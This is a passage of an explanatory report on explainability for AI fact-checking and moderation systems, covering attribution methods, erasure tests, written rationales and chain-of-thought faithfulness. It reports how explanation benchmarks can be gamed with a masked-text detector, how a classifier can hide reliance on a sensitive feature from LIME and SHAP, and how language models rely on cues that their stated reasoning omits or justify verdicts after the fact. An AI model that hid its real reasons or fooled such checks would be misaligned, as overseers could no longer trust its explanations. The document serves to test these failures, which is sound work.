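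To test highlighted words, DeYoung and colleagues removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and averaged the changes. They did the same with randomly ranked words for comparison. The table gives their results for one classifier on FEVER, the set of claims paired with evidence.

| How the method ranks words | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
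| Attention weights | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| Simple gradients | 0.059 | 0.136 |
| LIME | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| At random | 0.034 | 0.122 |

Attention weights did hardly any better than chance. This result comes from a single older classifier, but it is a reason to be cautious about attention-based highlights, such as those the Verification Assistant uses for framing and genre.

### Why deleting words is a problem

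Deleting the important words from the council claim might leave "The council its on last year". This is unlike anything a model trained on normal sentences has processed, so its confidence might fall because the text is ungrammatical, regardless of what information the deleted words carried.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, exploited this weakness to inflate scores on the erasure tests. They added a detector that could tell ordinary texts from texts with words removed. For ordinary texts, the system returned the original model's answer. It reported no confidence in the original verdict when the explanation had been removed from the text, and full confidence when only the explanation remained.

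With the detector, the comprehensiveness of attention highlights on film reviews rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions and highlights for ordinary reviews stayed the same. Randomly chosen highlights scored 0.65 with the detector, higher than the 0.38 LIME scored without it. An operator therefore shouldn't accept a vendor's high score on an erasure test as proof that the explanations are faithful.

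Hsia and colleagues discuss several attempts to fix the problem. One is to delete the important words from the training texts as well and retrain the model, so that it has been trained on texts with gaps. But the retrained model is not the one that produced the original scores. Another is to add randomly masked copies of texts to the training data from the start, which only an operator who can train the model can do.

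A third method, EVAL-X, trains a separate model on masked texts and checks whether that model can predict the label from the explanation alone. Hsia and colleagues showed that an explanation can get the best possible score by encoding the label. For example, an explainer could select a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. The separate model would learn to predict the label from the punctuation mark, but a reader couldn't tell from it why a review was positive.

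Removing whole documents causes less trouble because a verifier normally has to handle searches that return different numbers of documents. Running it with no documents may still be unnatural if every training example came with evidence. An operator can check this by starting from irrelevant documents, such as C, instead of none and comparing the shares.

### Where attributions mislead

Different attribution methods often highlight different words in the same text. Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because the methods measure different things. In the council example, −0.45 is A's average effect over all orders, while −0.50 is the effect of removing A from the full set. A reviewer should know which one the screen shows.

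The shares can also vary because of how they are estimated. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrates that LIME's explanations have their own sources of uncertainty. LIME deletes words at random, so running it twice can produce different shares. The operator can repeat the calculation and show the range, or use every combination of documents when there are only a few.

A dishonest developer can also design a model to deceive these methods. According to Hsia and colleagues, Slack and colleagues built a classifier that relied on a sensitive feature, such as one related to race or sex, without LIME or SHAP ranking it as the most important. This works because the altered inputs that these methods generate look different from real ones, so the classifier can behave differently on them. A vendor could use the same technique to hide that a scorer marks down particular outlets. This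 matters less to an organisation that built its own scorer. Natural edits, such as replacing one outlet's name with another, are also harder to tell apart from real inputs than deletions are.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more general limit for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline. It is linear if, when the model adds separate functions of each feature, each feature's share depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions.

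The theorem concerns what happens to the output if a feature changes a little. Someone who answers this from the attribution alone can't be sure of doing better than guessing, because:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Suppose we want to know whether the model responds to a feature at all. Sensitivity is then the worst-case probability of correctly recognising a model that does respond, and specificity is the worst-case probability of correctly recognising one that does not. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches the limit.

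For example, suppose a scorer rates articles only by the percentage of sentences that name a source. An article at 40% scores 0.60, and the average score over all articles is 0.50, so the feature's share must be +0.10. That share doesn't show whether naming one more source would raise or lower the score, which depends on how the score changes with the percentage around 40%.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained neural networks on eight standard datasets of tables and images, where SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. Simpler methods, including plain gradients and LIME, sometimes did better on tables, but no method did well on images.

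The theorem's limits matter for fact-checking because it assumes a flexible model and features that can take many values, whereas a document is either present or absent. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and running the model repeatedly to answer it. For example, A's share of −0.45 doesn't show whether the first verifier used the figures in the accounts. To test this, the operator can change 2.6 million to 4.0 million and run the model again. If the score stays near 0.20, the verifier is responding to something other than the figures.

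Attributions can also hide the way pieces of evidence work together. Suppose two documents together lower a score from 0.50 to 0.10, and each has a Shapley value of −0.20. There are at least two ways this could happen:

| Documents | Score with either one | Score with both | Effect of removing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts for two different years, each giving one year's spending | 0.50 | 0.10 | The score returns to 0.50 |
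| Two copies of the same accounts | 0.10 | 0.10 | None |

If a verdict depends on two documents together, a mistake in either would undermine it, but if the documents are copies of each other, losing one makes no difference. Shapley values give each document the same share in both cases because they average over the orders in which the documents can be added, as Lundberg and Lee explain. With a handful of documents, the operator can distinguish the cases by showing the score for each combination. That isn't practical for the hundreds of words in an article, where a negation or a sarcastic remark can reverse the meaning of words several lines away.

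### What attributions reveal about moderation errors

Dhara and Sheth (2026) compared SHAP and integrated gradients on a classifier of toxic comments. Their paper, *Beyond Accuracy*, shares its title with a separate satellite-image study. They trained RoBERTa on 20,000 comments from news sites and tested it on 4,000 others. Its accuracy was 94%, but a program that called every comment harmless would have reached 92%. The classifier missed 120 of the 316 toxic comments and flagged 118 harmless ones.

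In wrongly flagged comments, SHAP sometimes put most of the weight on a single swear word or political term. One of these comments was sarcastic about Hillary Clinton looking down on the "deplorable masses". In toxic comments that the classifier missed, the insult was often indirect, and the attributions were weak and scattered. These patterns suggest the classifier depends too much on individual words.

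Integrated gradients spread the weight over more words. For one comment the classifier correctly judged harmless, the highest-ranked words were "away", "war" and "to", and "http" was also in the top eight. Dhara and Sheth interpret the wider spread as greater sensitivity to context, but it could be noise. They picked the examples by hand and ran no erasure test, so the comparison doesn't show which method was more faithful. A moderator could test SHAP's explanation by replacing the highlighted word with a milder one and scoring the comment again.

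In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) combined attributions with a test of this kind. In 2024 they audited five commercial moderation services, run by Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw (a Google subsidiary). They used SHAP to explain errors on two hate-speech datasets, which took more than a million queries.

The words that contributed most to harmless text being scored as hateful included "gay", "muslim" and "jews". For Google's service, 26 of the 50 most influential groups of words were terms for people's identities. In hateful text that the services missed, positive words such as "lucky" and "health" often lowered the score. Two of the researchers read a sample of the errors and judged that 6% to 27% of the wrongly flagged text, depending on the service, was neutral sentences mentioning a group.

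Hartmann and colleagues applied SHAP only to errors, and both datasets contain many identity terms, so these results alone don't prove that the services rely on such terms in general. They therefore also swapped a term for a marginalised group with one for a dominant group and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher for hate on average than their counterparts. In one of the datasets, 85% of the sentences containing the neutral identity terms they tested were labelled as hate speech, so a model trained on similar data could easily learn to treat those terms as signs of hate.

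Google's service had wrongly flagged many harmless sentences about Muslims, but surprisingly, swapping the identity term made little difference to its scores. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that related words such as "Islam" may have caused the false flags. The services may have changed since 2024, but the same test works on any scorer that accepts text.

A credibility scorer could learn similar shortcuts from the names of politicians, parties or places. To test for this with the council claim, the operator could replace the council's name with another throughout the claim and the evidence. The figures would still show a rise of 30%, so the score should stay close to 0.20.

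## Written rationales and whether they reflect the model

An operator can test whether the verifier used the figures in the council's accounts by changing a figure and running the verifier again. Most reviewers will instead rely on a sentence beside the score, such as "The accounts show a rise of 30%, not a doubling." Whether that sentence could describe how the verifier arrived at 0.20 depends first on how the system produced the sentence.

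### Four ways to produce a rationale

The simplest way to produce a written rationale is to have a language model summarise the relevant documents after the verifier has returned its score (0.20, for example). The summary can't have influenced the score, so it doesn't show how the verifier reached its verdict. It can show that the evidence supports the verdict, which is often what a fact-checker most needs.

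A system can also pass the score to a second model to explain. How much the explanation can show about the first model depends on what the second model receives. TRACE's explainer receives only the text and the score, so it can only suggest reasons that would fit. MoMoE's explainer can report how several models voted, but not why. An explainer that received Shapley values could report that the accounts lowered the score by 0.45 on average.

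Many systems prompt one language model for a verdict and reasons in a single answer. Most language models write one word at a time, basing each on the words before it. If the answer begins with "False", that verdict can affect the reasons that follow, but not the reverse. The verdict and reasons may still draw on the same information, since both come from the same model and input, but this isn't guaranteed.

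Alternatively, the model can write out its reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before giving its verdict. Because the reasoning comes first, it can affect the verdict, but the model might have given the same verdict without it. Only an experiment can show whether the reasoning made a difference.

### Models that reason from a policy

Reasoning before labeling suits moderation, where a model has to apply written rules. In October 2025 OpenAI published details of two moderation models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The operator supplies a policy along with the content, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before it labels the content. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that an operator can change a rule by editing the policy, because the policy is not built into the model during training. It adds that developers can review the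 chain of thought to understand how the model reaches its decisions.

Suppose a platform's policy bans false claims about how to vote but has no rule about council spending. The model should reason that no rule applies to the council post and leave it up. If the operator adds a rule against false claims about public finances, the label should change. Deleting the rule that a rationale cites and running the model again is a simple test of that rationale. If the label stays the same and no other rule covers the post, the cited rule probably didn't determine the label.

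OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) measured accuracy by applying several policies at once and counting an answer as right only if it was correct under all of them. The larger model was right 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for the general-purpose model gpt-5-thinking and 52.2% for a model OpenAI uses internally. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better. Reasoning about every post takes a lot of time and computing power, so OpenAI uses small classifiers to choose which posts its internal model examines.

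According to the same report, the chains of thought can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was supposed to interpret, so a moderator should check that a cited rule exists. OpenAI did not directly train the chains of thought to meet any standard. Such training might remove some errors, but it might also teach a model to write acceptable reasoning without changing how it reaches its verdicts.

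According to Blasting News' *OpenAI lancia strumenti open source per la sicurezza AI dei giovani* (2026), OpenAI released prewritten policies for gpt-oss-safeguard in March 2026 that are meant to protect teenagers from content such as graphic violence. A misinformation policy would be harder to apply because the operator would also have to retrieve evidence about the claim and supply it to the model.

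Other developers are building similar models. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) lists one called SingGuard, which adapts to a supplied policy and handles other media as well as text. *RealGuard* (2026) uses latent reasoning, which happens in a model's internal states instead of in words, so any rationale a moderator reads would have to come from a separate step.

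*ConsisGuard* (2026) objects that most evaluations of reasoning moderation models mainly check whether the final label is right. It proposes two further requirements, that the rationale apply the policy correctly and that the label follow from the rationale. A model that misquotes the policy as banning all false claims, and removes the council post on that basis, fails only the first. A model that correctly reasons that no rule applies, but removes the post anyway, fails only the second. However, a model could meet both requirements with a rationale it wrote to fit a label it had already chosen.

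### Explaining first can lower accuracy

Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ExPO-HM*, tested a 7-billion-parameter model on three collections of memes that people had labelled hateful or harmless. After training on the labels, the model did better when it gave its verdict directly than when it explained first. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| Training and order of the answer | HatefulMemes | MAMI | PrideMM |
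|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels, verdict only | 75.0 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained on labels, explanation first | 74.5 | 72.8 | 68.3 |
| Rewarded for correct verdicts, explanation first | 74.5 | 76.8 | 73.2 |
| ExPO-HM, explanation first | 81.1 | 82.3 | 78.7 |

The losses in the second row may not be due to training the model to give labels without explanations, since Mei and colleagues found that training it on its own successful explanations worked even less well. Rewarding it for correct verdicts reduced the largest loss from 7.3 points to 2.4. Before any of this training, explaining first raised F1 by 6 points on HatefulMemes and lowered it by 6 on PrideMM.

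Mei and colleagues identify two causes. The explanations often missed the group under attack or the rule at issue, and rewarding correct yes-or-no answers gave the model too little guidance on how to reason. Their remedy, ExPO-HM, imitates how human moderators are trained. The model first learns from a written policy manual to label kinds of attack and their targets. It then practises reasoning about those labels, with yes-or-no questions added halfway through this stage.

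ExPO-HM also rewards the model according to how certain it is of its verdict after writing the explanation. A correct verdict earns the full reward at about 98% confidence and nothing at 80%, while a confident wrong verdict is penalized. On HatefulMemes, F1 rose from 74.5 to 75.8 with the policy manual, to 78.4 with the staged practice and to 81.1 with the certainty reward.

So a model can explain before giving its verdict without losing accuracy. But the explanations may not have caused the improvement, because ExPO-HM also learned from detailed labels that weren't used to train the model in the first row. The best earlier system that gave verdicts directly scored only about one point lower than ExPO-HM on each collection. The certainty reward also doesn't make the explanations faithful. The model still receives the meme as input when it gives its verdict, so its certainty may come entirely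 from the meme.

In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, a study of chatbot moderation, Na (2026) found no benefit from reasoning. Na trained two versions of the same small language model on 127,465 examples, one to write a chain of thought before its verdict and the other to give only the verdict. The F1 score was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. With a different base model, reasoning lowered F1 from 80.0 to 73.0.

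Reasoning may also make score thresholds less effective. When Na set thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless items, a model trained only on labels caught 44.8% of the harmful ones, while an existing reasoning model caught 10.1%. Na attributes the difference to the reasoning model's scores, which cluster near 0 and 1 and therefore rank the items poorly. The two models also differ in design, so reasoning may not be the only cause. An operator who adds reasoning to a verifier should check whether a threshold of 0.30 still separates claims as well as before.

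Na accepts that a readable rationale is useful for auditing even if it doesn't improve the verdict, and suggests generating one only when somebody asks. This would save a lot of computing, but a rationale written after the verdict could not have caused it. Na also expects reasoning to help more with rules that involve several steps or require looking things up. Checking the council claim fits that description better than spotting an insult does, because it requires finding two figures and comparing their ratio with "doubled".

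### How to test a rationale

A cue test adds a detail to the input that should not affect the verdict, then checks whether the rationale mentions that detail when the verdict changes. In an invented example, an operator records the verifier's verdicts and rationales for 200 posts, adds a partisan label such as "shared by a supporter of Party X" to each, and runs the verifier again. The operator picks the party at random, so the label is unrelated to whether a post is true.

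The verdict changes for 60 posts. Of the 60 new rationales, 15 mention the label, so the disclosure rate is 25%. The other 45 give reasons such as weak sourcing, so a reviewer who read only those would not know that the label had probably changed the verdicts.

Some of the 60 changes may be unrelated to the label, because language models can give different answers to the same input. If running the posts twice without a label changes 10 verdicts, then about 50 of the 60 changes are due to the label. If all 15 disclosures are among those 50, the disclosure rate is 30%. With so few changed verdicts, chance could also move the rate by about 11 points either way.

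The 140 posts whose verdicts stayed the same provide a useful comparison. If 35 of their rationales mention the label, that is also 25%, so the reviewer can't infer from a mention whether the label had an effect. Someone also has to read the mentions, because a statement such as "The poster supports Party X, but this has no bearing on the claim" shouldn't count as disclosure if the label changed the verdict.

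Even a disclosure rate of 100% would apply only to the cue the operator tested. The verifier might still mark down posts for bad spelling and never mention it, or it might have learned to mention party labels whenever they appear. If the label changes no verdicts, the test shows that the verifier isn't sensitive to it, but doesn't show whether its rationales are faithful.

Other tests interfere with the reasoning itself, so they only work with a model that reasons before its verdict. For the council claim, the operator could cut the reasoning off after the first sentence and ask for the verdict. If the score is already 0.20, the rest of the reasoning made no difference to it. The operator could also replace "a rise of 30%" with "a rise of 100%" and let the model continue. If the score jumps to 0.80, the score depends on the written reasoning. If it stays at 0.20, the model may have ignored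 the written reasoning, or it may have gone back to the accounts and corrected the error, so the operator should read what it wrote next.

A verifier can pass the alteration test and still fail a cue test. For example, the party label might lead it to write only the arguments against a claim. Those arguments might then determine the verdict, even though the label appears nowhere in them.

The operator can also check whether the verdict follows from the rationale by removing the verdict and words such as "false", giving the rest to another person or model, and asking which verdict it supports. A mismatch shows that something went wrong, but a match is only weak evidence that the rationale reflects how the model reached its verdict, because a rationale written to fit the verdict would also match. Annotators in a study by Mei and colleagues judged that the verdict followed from the explanation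 in 100% of cases for ExPO-HM and 96% for the model rewarded only for correct verdicts. These figures measure whether the explanations are consistent with the verdicts, which doesn't establish that they are faithful to the model.

### Evidence from cue tests

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that language models often relied on hidden cues without mentioning them in their chains of thought, as Tapwal, Kumar and Maple recount in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026). In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested newer reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. These models also disclosed hints at low rates, even when the hints had clearly influenced their answers.

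Tapwal and colleagues tested five open language models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, as judges. The models had to pick the better of two summaries and explain the choice. In most of the tests, the two summaries were paraphrases with the same content, so a good judge should have called a tie. The researchers varied only the labels, which attributed each summary to either a language model or an older kind of program.

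With an ordinary prompt, the judges almost never called a tie. When Tapwal and colleagues showed them swapped labels and then the correct ones, 76% to 85% of the verdicts changed, depending on the judge, although the summaries stayed the same. The correction itself may have caused some of these changes, since telling a model that it had the wrong information encourages it to change its answer.

In another test, the researchers rewrote one summary in a more assertive tone without changing its facts. This moved 4% to 11% of verdicts towards that summary, and about half to two thirds of the explanations reflected the change in tone, for example by treating confident wording as a sign of precision. Such an explanation makes a preference that came from style look like a judgement about content. A credibility scorer could similarly favour a confidently worded rumour and cite its precision as the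 reason.

Making the judges reason about accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before choosing did not solve this. The assertive tone changed 8% to 14% of verdicts, slightly more than without this step. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that an assertive tone scores better on criteria such as fluency.

A stricter procedure worked better. The judge is told to write notes quoting the text, score the summaries using only those notes, and then give its verdict. With this procedure, the assertive tone changed at most 2% of verdicts, and correcting the labels changed 5% to 22%. For the council claim, the judge would have to quote page 31 and paragraph 4 before assessing the claim. However, the researchers' prompt still includes the labels and the full summaries, so the model might not rely only on its notes. Passing only the notes to a separate model would enforce this restriction.

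The results for verdicts are easier to interpret than those for explanations. Tapwal and colleagues report that when labels changed but the verdict did not, the explanations differed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By their formula, 0.5 means unrelated and 1 means opposite, so explanations of the same verdict would have been less alike than unrelated texts, which is hard to believe. The study also gives no confidence intervals and covers summaries, not credibility.

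The identity-term swaps that Hartmann and colleagues used could also serve as a cue test for moderation. If replacing "gay" with "straight" changes the verdict on a post and neither rationale mentions the group, the rationales have left out something that affected the verdict.

### Evidence from changing the reasoning

Na tested whether a moderation model's reasoning affected its verdicts by having the model write several new chains of thought for each item. The majority verdict changed for only 5.08% of items. Na also trained a probe on the model's activations at the verdict and applied it to earlier points in the reasoning. The probe's average confidence that an item was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start and at the end of the reasoning. Na concludes that the model settles on a verdict first and then justifies it.

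The evidence for this is suggestive but not conclusive. New chains of thought for the same item often make the same argument, so the verdict could stay the same even if it depended entirely on the reasoning. To rule this out, Na would have had to insert false steps. The probe shows that information about the verdict was present early, but not that the model could no longer change its verdict.

In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, Devasier (2026) inserted false reasoning into a fact-checking task. The experiment used LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model, which starts with a row of blanks and can fill them in any order, taking into account what it has already filled in. Devasier could therefore set any part of the answer in advance and have the model complete the rest. The model was given 500 real claims from AVeriTeC, along with evidence that people had collected for them, and had to label each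 claim as supported or refuted.

LLaDA usually filled in its verdict within the first few steps, even when the prompt asked for the justification first. The order of the text on the screen therefore doesn't show the order in which this model filled it in, though a reviewer who saw the reasons above the verdict would naturally assume that the reasons came first.

Devasier then forced the model to give wrong verdicts and examined its justifications. After reading about 50 of them, Devasier drew up categories and used another language model to sort the justifications.

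| Justification for the wrong verdict | Share | How a reviewer could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted the verdict and supported the correct one | 44% | Compare the justification with the verdict |
| Contained a logical error | 37% | Follow the argument step by step |
| Invented facts that were not in the evidence | 13% | Open the evidence |
| Failed in some other way | 6% | Depends on the failure |

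The model therefore produced a flawed justification for the wrong verdict in 56% of cases. Every verdict here was wrong by design, so this figure doesn't measure how often its ordinary justifications are flawed. But when a verifier makes a mistake, a reviewer can't count on being able to detect it from the rationale.

Devasier then gave the model corrupted justifications from this test, with words such as "true" and "false" hidden, and had it fill in the verdict. It was right only 57.3% of the time, and 17.2% of the time on claims that were supported. With justifications written by people, it was right 97.1% of the time. The model's verdict can therefore depend heavily on the written reasons, even though it normally reaches a verdict before writing them.

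This dependence can reduce accuracy. When Devasier made the model fill in half of the justification before giving a verdict, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 79.2%, and when the model had to fill in 90%, it fell to 71.9%. The model often had the correct verdict early on and abandoned it as errors built up in its reasons. Merely prompting for the reasons first did not reduce accuracy, which was 89.0%. These figures come from single runs of one unusual model, and Devasier cautions that they may not apply to other types of model.

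How much the reasoning matters also seems to depend on the model's initial confidence. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. They first measured each model's confidence without reasoning, then had it reason before answering. In the case they analysed most closely, higher initial confidence went with shorter reasoning that mostly defended one answer and gave fewer grounds for rejecting the others. The model was also more likely to end up with its original answer.

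Reasoning helped most with mathematics. One model's accuracy on a set of algebra problems rose from 24% to 53%, while another's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 71% to 69%. The algebra gain would be hard to explain if the reasoning only justified an answer the model already had. The findings on confidence are correlations, so something else about the easier questions might explain the shorter reasoning.

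An operator can use this method by having the verifier score a claim without reasoning and comparing the result with the usual score. If the council claim scores 0.20 either way, the reasoning may have had little effect. If it repeatedly scores 0.50 without reasoning and 0.20 with it, the reasoning probably contributed to the lower score, and the operator can alter individual steps to find out which ones mattered.

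The models that Na, Devasier, and Wan and colleagues tested had at most about 8 billion parameters. Larger models may follow their own reasoning more closely or less closely, so an operator should run the tests on the model it uses and repeat them after an update.

### When a rationale counts as an explanation

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that a model that gives plausible reasons should be credited with writing rationales, but not with explaining decisions. Wang writes about models that explain human choices, but the argument also applies to a model that explains a verifier. A system could correctly predict a decision and give a convincing reason for it without having any information about what caused the decision.

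Wang proposes comparing the explanation with what a weaker system could produce. For the council claim, that system would be a language model that receives the claim, the documents and the verdict, but has no access to the verifier. If its rationales are as convincing as the verifier's own, then being convincing is no evidence that the verifier's rationales are faithful. The explainer in TRACE already writes its rationales without access to the verifier.

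Wang also asks for an explanation specific enough to test. "This explains the score" is too vague, but "the score is low because of the figures on page 31" can be tested by changing those figures and checking whether the score changes. If the score changes, Wang would credit that explanation for that type of claim, but not everything the verifier writes.

One objection Wang discusses is that an explanation is whatever helps someone understand or contest a decision. By this standard, "The accounts show a rise of 30%" is a good explanation even if the verifier never used the accounts, because it lets the reviewer check the claim. Another objection is that people also give reasons after the fact. Fact-checkers admit that their published write-ups are tidier than their research, and nobody rejects a fact-check for that. Wang replies that researchers don't take people's explanations of their own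 decisions at face value either, and treat them as data that need checking.

A better reason to take rationales seriously is that verdicts sometimes depend on them. If changing a step in the reasoning reliably changes the verdict, that step is part of the cause, and a reviewer who finds an error in it has reason to doubt the score. Devasier's experiment and the gains in mathematics support this. It is also compatible with Wang's argument, because altering the reasoning is the sort of test Wang asks for.

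The two sides disagree mainly about how useful a rationale is before anyone has run such a test. An untested rationale can help a reviewer a great deal in deciding about a single claim, provided the reviewer can check it against the evidence, but it is very little help in deciding how far to trust the next score, however good it sounds. An operator can make this clear on the screen by stating how the system produced the text, for example: "Summary of the evidence, written after the score. It may not describe how the system reached the score."

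### Unfaithful rationales and false ones

A rationale can misrepresent the model, the evidence or both. Suppose one rationale for the council claim correctly states that spending rose from 2.0 to 2.6 million, while another puts the second figure at 2.06 million, a rise of only 3%.

| Rationale | The verifier relied on the figure stated | The verifier relied on the claim's wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Spending rose to 2.6 million" | Faithful and true | Unfaithful but true |
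| "Spending rose to 2.06 million" | Faithful but false | Unfaithful and false |

A reviewer can catch the false figure by opening page 31 of the accounts, but the operator has to run the verifier repeatedly with altered inputs to catch the unfaithful rationale. A program that checks every figure in a rationale against the documents would remove the false statements, but the verifier could still base its scores on wording alone.

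A rationale that contains an error can be more useful than a correct one if it reflects how the model reached its score. If the verifier misread 2.6 as 2.06, a faithful rationale shows the mistake, and the reviewer knows to disregard the score and check the figures by hand. A summary written afterwards from the correct figures would hide the mistake.

In one of Devasier's examples, a false statement in the justification led the model to reject a true claim. The claim was that Amy Coney Barrett was confirmed as a Supreme Court justice on 26 October 2020. The evidence confirmed the appointment but gave no date. The corrupted justification gave the date as 26 September, and the model had to base its verdict on that justification. A reviewer who checked the evidence would have seen that it didn't support the September date.

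## Measuring explanation quality and its effect on reviewers

Devasier's experiment had no reviewers, so it can't show how often people would catch an error like the wrong date in the Barrett justification. To find out, researchers have to show people explanations of wrong scores and record what they decide. Most published measures of explanation quality take less work and involve comparing an explanation with passages that people have marked, applying a rubric or asking for ratings. An explanation can do well on all of these and still persuade a reviewer to accept a wrong score.

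### Agreement with marked passages

HateXplain, published in 2021, is a collection of posts in which people labelled hate speech and marked the words behind their decisions. Researchers can measure how far a model's highlights overlap with the marked words. For the council claim, a person might mark "doubled its spending", while the verifier's explanation highlights "doubled" and "consultants". Only "doubled" appears in both, which is half of the highlighted words and a third of the marked words, so the F1 is 0.40.

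A high overlap means that the explanation resembles the reasons people would give, which makes it plausible but not necessarily faithful. If the verifier relied on "consultants" because of a quirk in its training data, highlighting that word would be a useful warning but would lower the overlap.

People also disagree about the labels themselves. Hu and Lee (2026) point out in *HateXScore* that some of HateXplain's annotators labelled reclaimed slurs (insults that the targeted group has adopted for itself) as hateful while others did not. A model that gives good reasons for its answer can therefore score lower only because its answer matches the minority label.

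### A rubric for hate-speech explanations

Hu and Lee's alternative scores the explanation itself and does not need marked passages. HateXScore is the plain average of four components.

| Component | What it checks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hate-type check | The explanation states whether the post is hateful | 0 or 1 |
| Quotation faithfulness | Masking the quoted words changes the model's probability of "hateful" | 0 to 1 |
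| Target-group identification | The explanation names a protected group and connects it to the attack | 0 or 1 |
| Consistency check | The verdict, quotation and group fit together | 0 or 1 |

For a post the model calls hateful, quotation faithfulness is the size of the change in probability. It is 0 if the explanation quotes nothing or the whole post. The consistency check then requires a quotation score of at least 0.3 and a named group.

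Suppose a model gives a post a 0.90 probability of being hateful. Its explanation states this conclusion, names the group under attack and quotes a slur. Masking the slur lowers the probability to 0.40, so quotation faithfulness is 0.50. The other three components are 1, and the average is 0.875. If the explanation had quoted an irrelevant phrase and masking it lowered the probability only to 0.85, quotation faithfulness would be 0.05 and consistency would be 0. The average would still be 0.51, because stating a conclusion and naming a group make up half of the possible score.

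The separate components are therefore more informative than the average. On HateCheck, a set of test sentences, Mistral-7B labelled 85% correctly and Qwen-7B 83%, but quotation faithfulness was 0.16 for Mistral-7B and 0.63 for Qwen-7B. An operator who compared only accuracy would have missed this difference. Quotation faithfulness has the same weakness as other erasure tests, since a masked post is unlike normal text.

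The published formulas also seem to work poorly for posts that a model calls harmless. For these posts, a quotation that doesn't change the probability gets the full faithfulness score, but the consistency check requires a quotation score below 0.3. An explanation that names a group gets credit for one component but not the other. Under these formulas, no explanation of a harmless verdict can score above 0.75.

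To validate the metric, Hu and Lee had three annotators with experience moderating hate speech read 600 explanations by GPT-4o. The annotators judged whether each explanation named the right group and whether it quoted text that influenced the prediction. Their agreement was 0.73 for groups and 0.76 for quotations, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the metric as a fourth rater raised these figures to 0.75 and 0.78.

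The metric agrees with the experienced annotators about as well as they agree with one another, so it is a reasonable substitute for a careful reader. But this agreement isn't evidence that the metric measures faithfulness, because the annotators saw only the post, the prediction and the explanation, and nobody can tell from those whether certain words influenced the model.

The metric may also help find doubtful labels. When a model disagreed with a dataset's label, the annotators sided with the model 75% of the time if its explanation scored above 0.5, and 23% of the time otherwise. Either the higher-scoring explanations came with better-reasoned verdicts, or the annotators found those explanations more persuasive.

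### Ratings from annotators and journalists

In *Explain the Flag*, Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate explanations directly. Their system combines a language model with lists of derogatory terms to flag hate speech in English, French and Greek, and then explains each flag. Eighteen annotators from organisations that work on subjects such as hate speech and digital rights rated the explanations from 1 to 5 for content (relevance, completeness and correctness) and for fluency (grammar and readability).

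| Language | Model | Flags that were right | Content | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 92% | 4.24 | 4.66 |
| English | Llama-based | 82% | 3.92 | 4.59 |
| French | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 96% | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| French | Llama-based | 92% | 4.40 | 4.66 |
| Greek | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 75% | 3.35 | 4.12 |
| Greek | Llama-based | 82% | 3.19 | 4.04 |

Liartis and colleagues report that explanations of wrong flags received lower content ratings but were still acceptably fluent. These explanations also tended to contain irrelevant or excessive detail, as the model was justifying a verdict that the post didn't support. Reviewers therefore can't rely on fluency to tell whether a flag is correct, but padding may be a sign that it's wrong.

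Liartis and colleagues attribute the low content ratings in Greek partly to the larger number of wrong flags. Something else must also contribute, because the Llama-based models were right about 82% of their flags in both English and Greek, yet the Greek explanations scored 0.73 lower for content. The raters had also labelled the same collection of posts, so they may have made up their minds before reading the explanations. A moderator who sees the flag before judging the post might be easier to persuade.

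Altoe, Pinto and Pinto, in *Explainable Automatic Fact-Checking for Journalists Augmentation in the Wild* (2025), collected ratings from 103 journalists, 93% of whom had fact-checking experience. Their system breaks a claim into ten yes-or-no questions, five written assuming the claim is true and five assuming it is false. It searches the web for each question, answers "yes", "no" or "unverified", and derives a verdict from the counts. It then writes an article and a summary explaining the verdict.

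The journalists read a description of the process and a worked example, then rated the system's output for five claims. About 92% found the process at least adequately explainable, and 93% found it at least adequately trustworthy. In 81% of evaluations, they considered the generated summary at least as credible and rigorous as one written by a human fact-checker.

Only 67% of evaluations found the two summaries factually aligned. If both percentages cover the same evaluations, in at least 14% of them a journalist judged that the generated summary differed factually from the human one but was no less credible. The human summary may sometimes have been weaker, or good writing may have made up for the factual differences.

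The study had no comparison group without explanations, and the journalists didn't have to decide whether to accept a verdict. On a mixed set of claims, the system's verdict was right or one step away on a five-step scale about 70% of the time. The ratings combine explanations of right and wrong verdicts, so they can't show whether the journalists would have noticed the errors.

### An experiment on decisions

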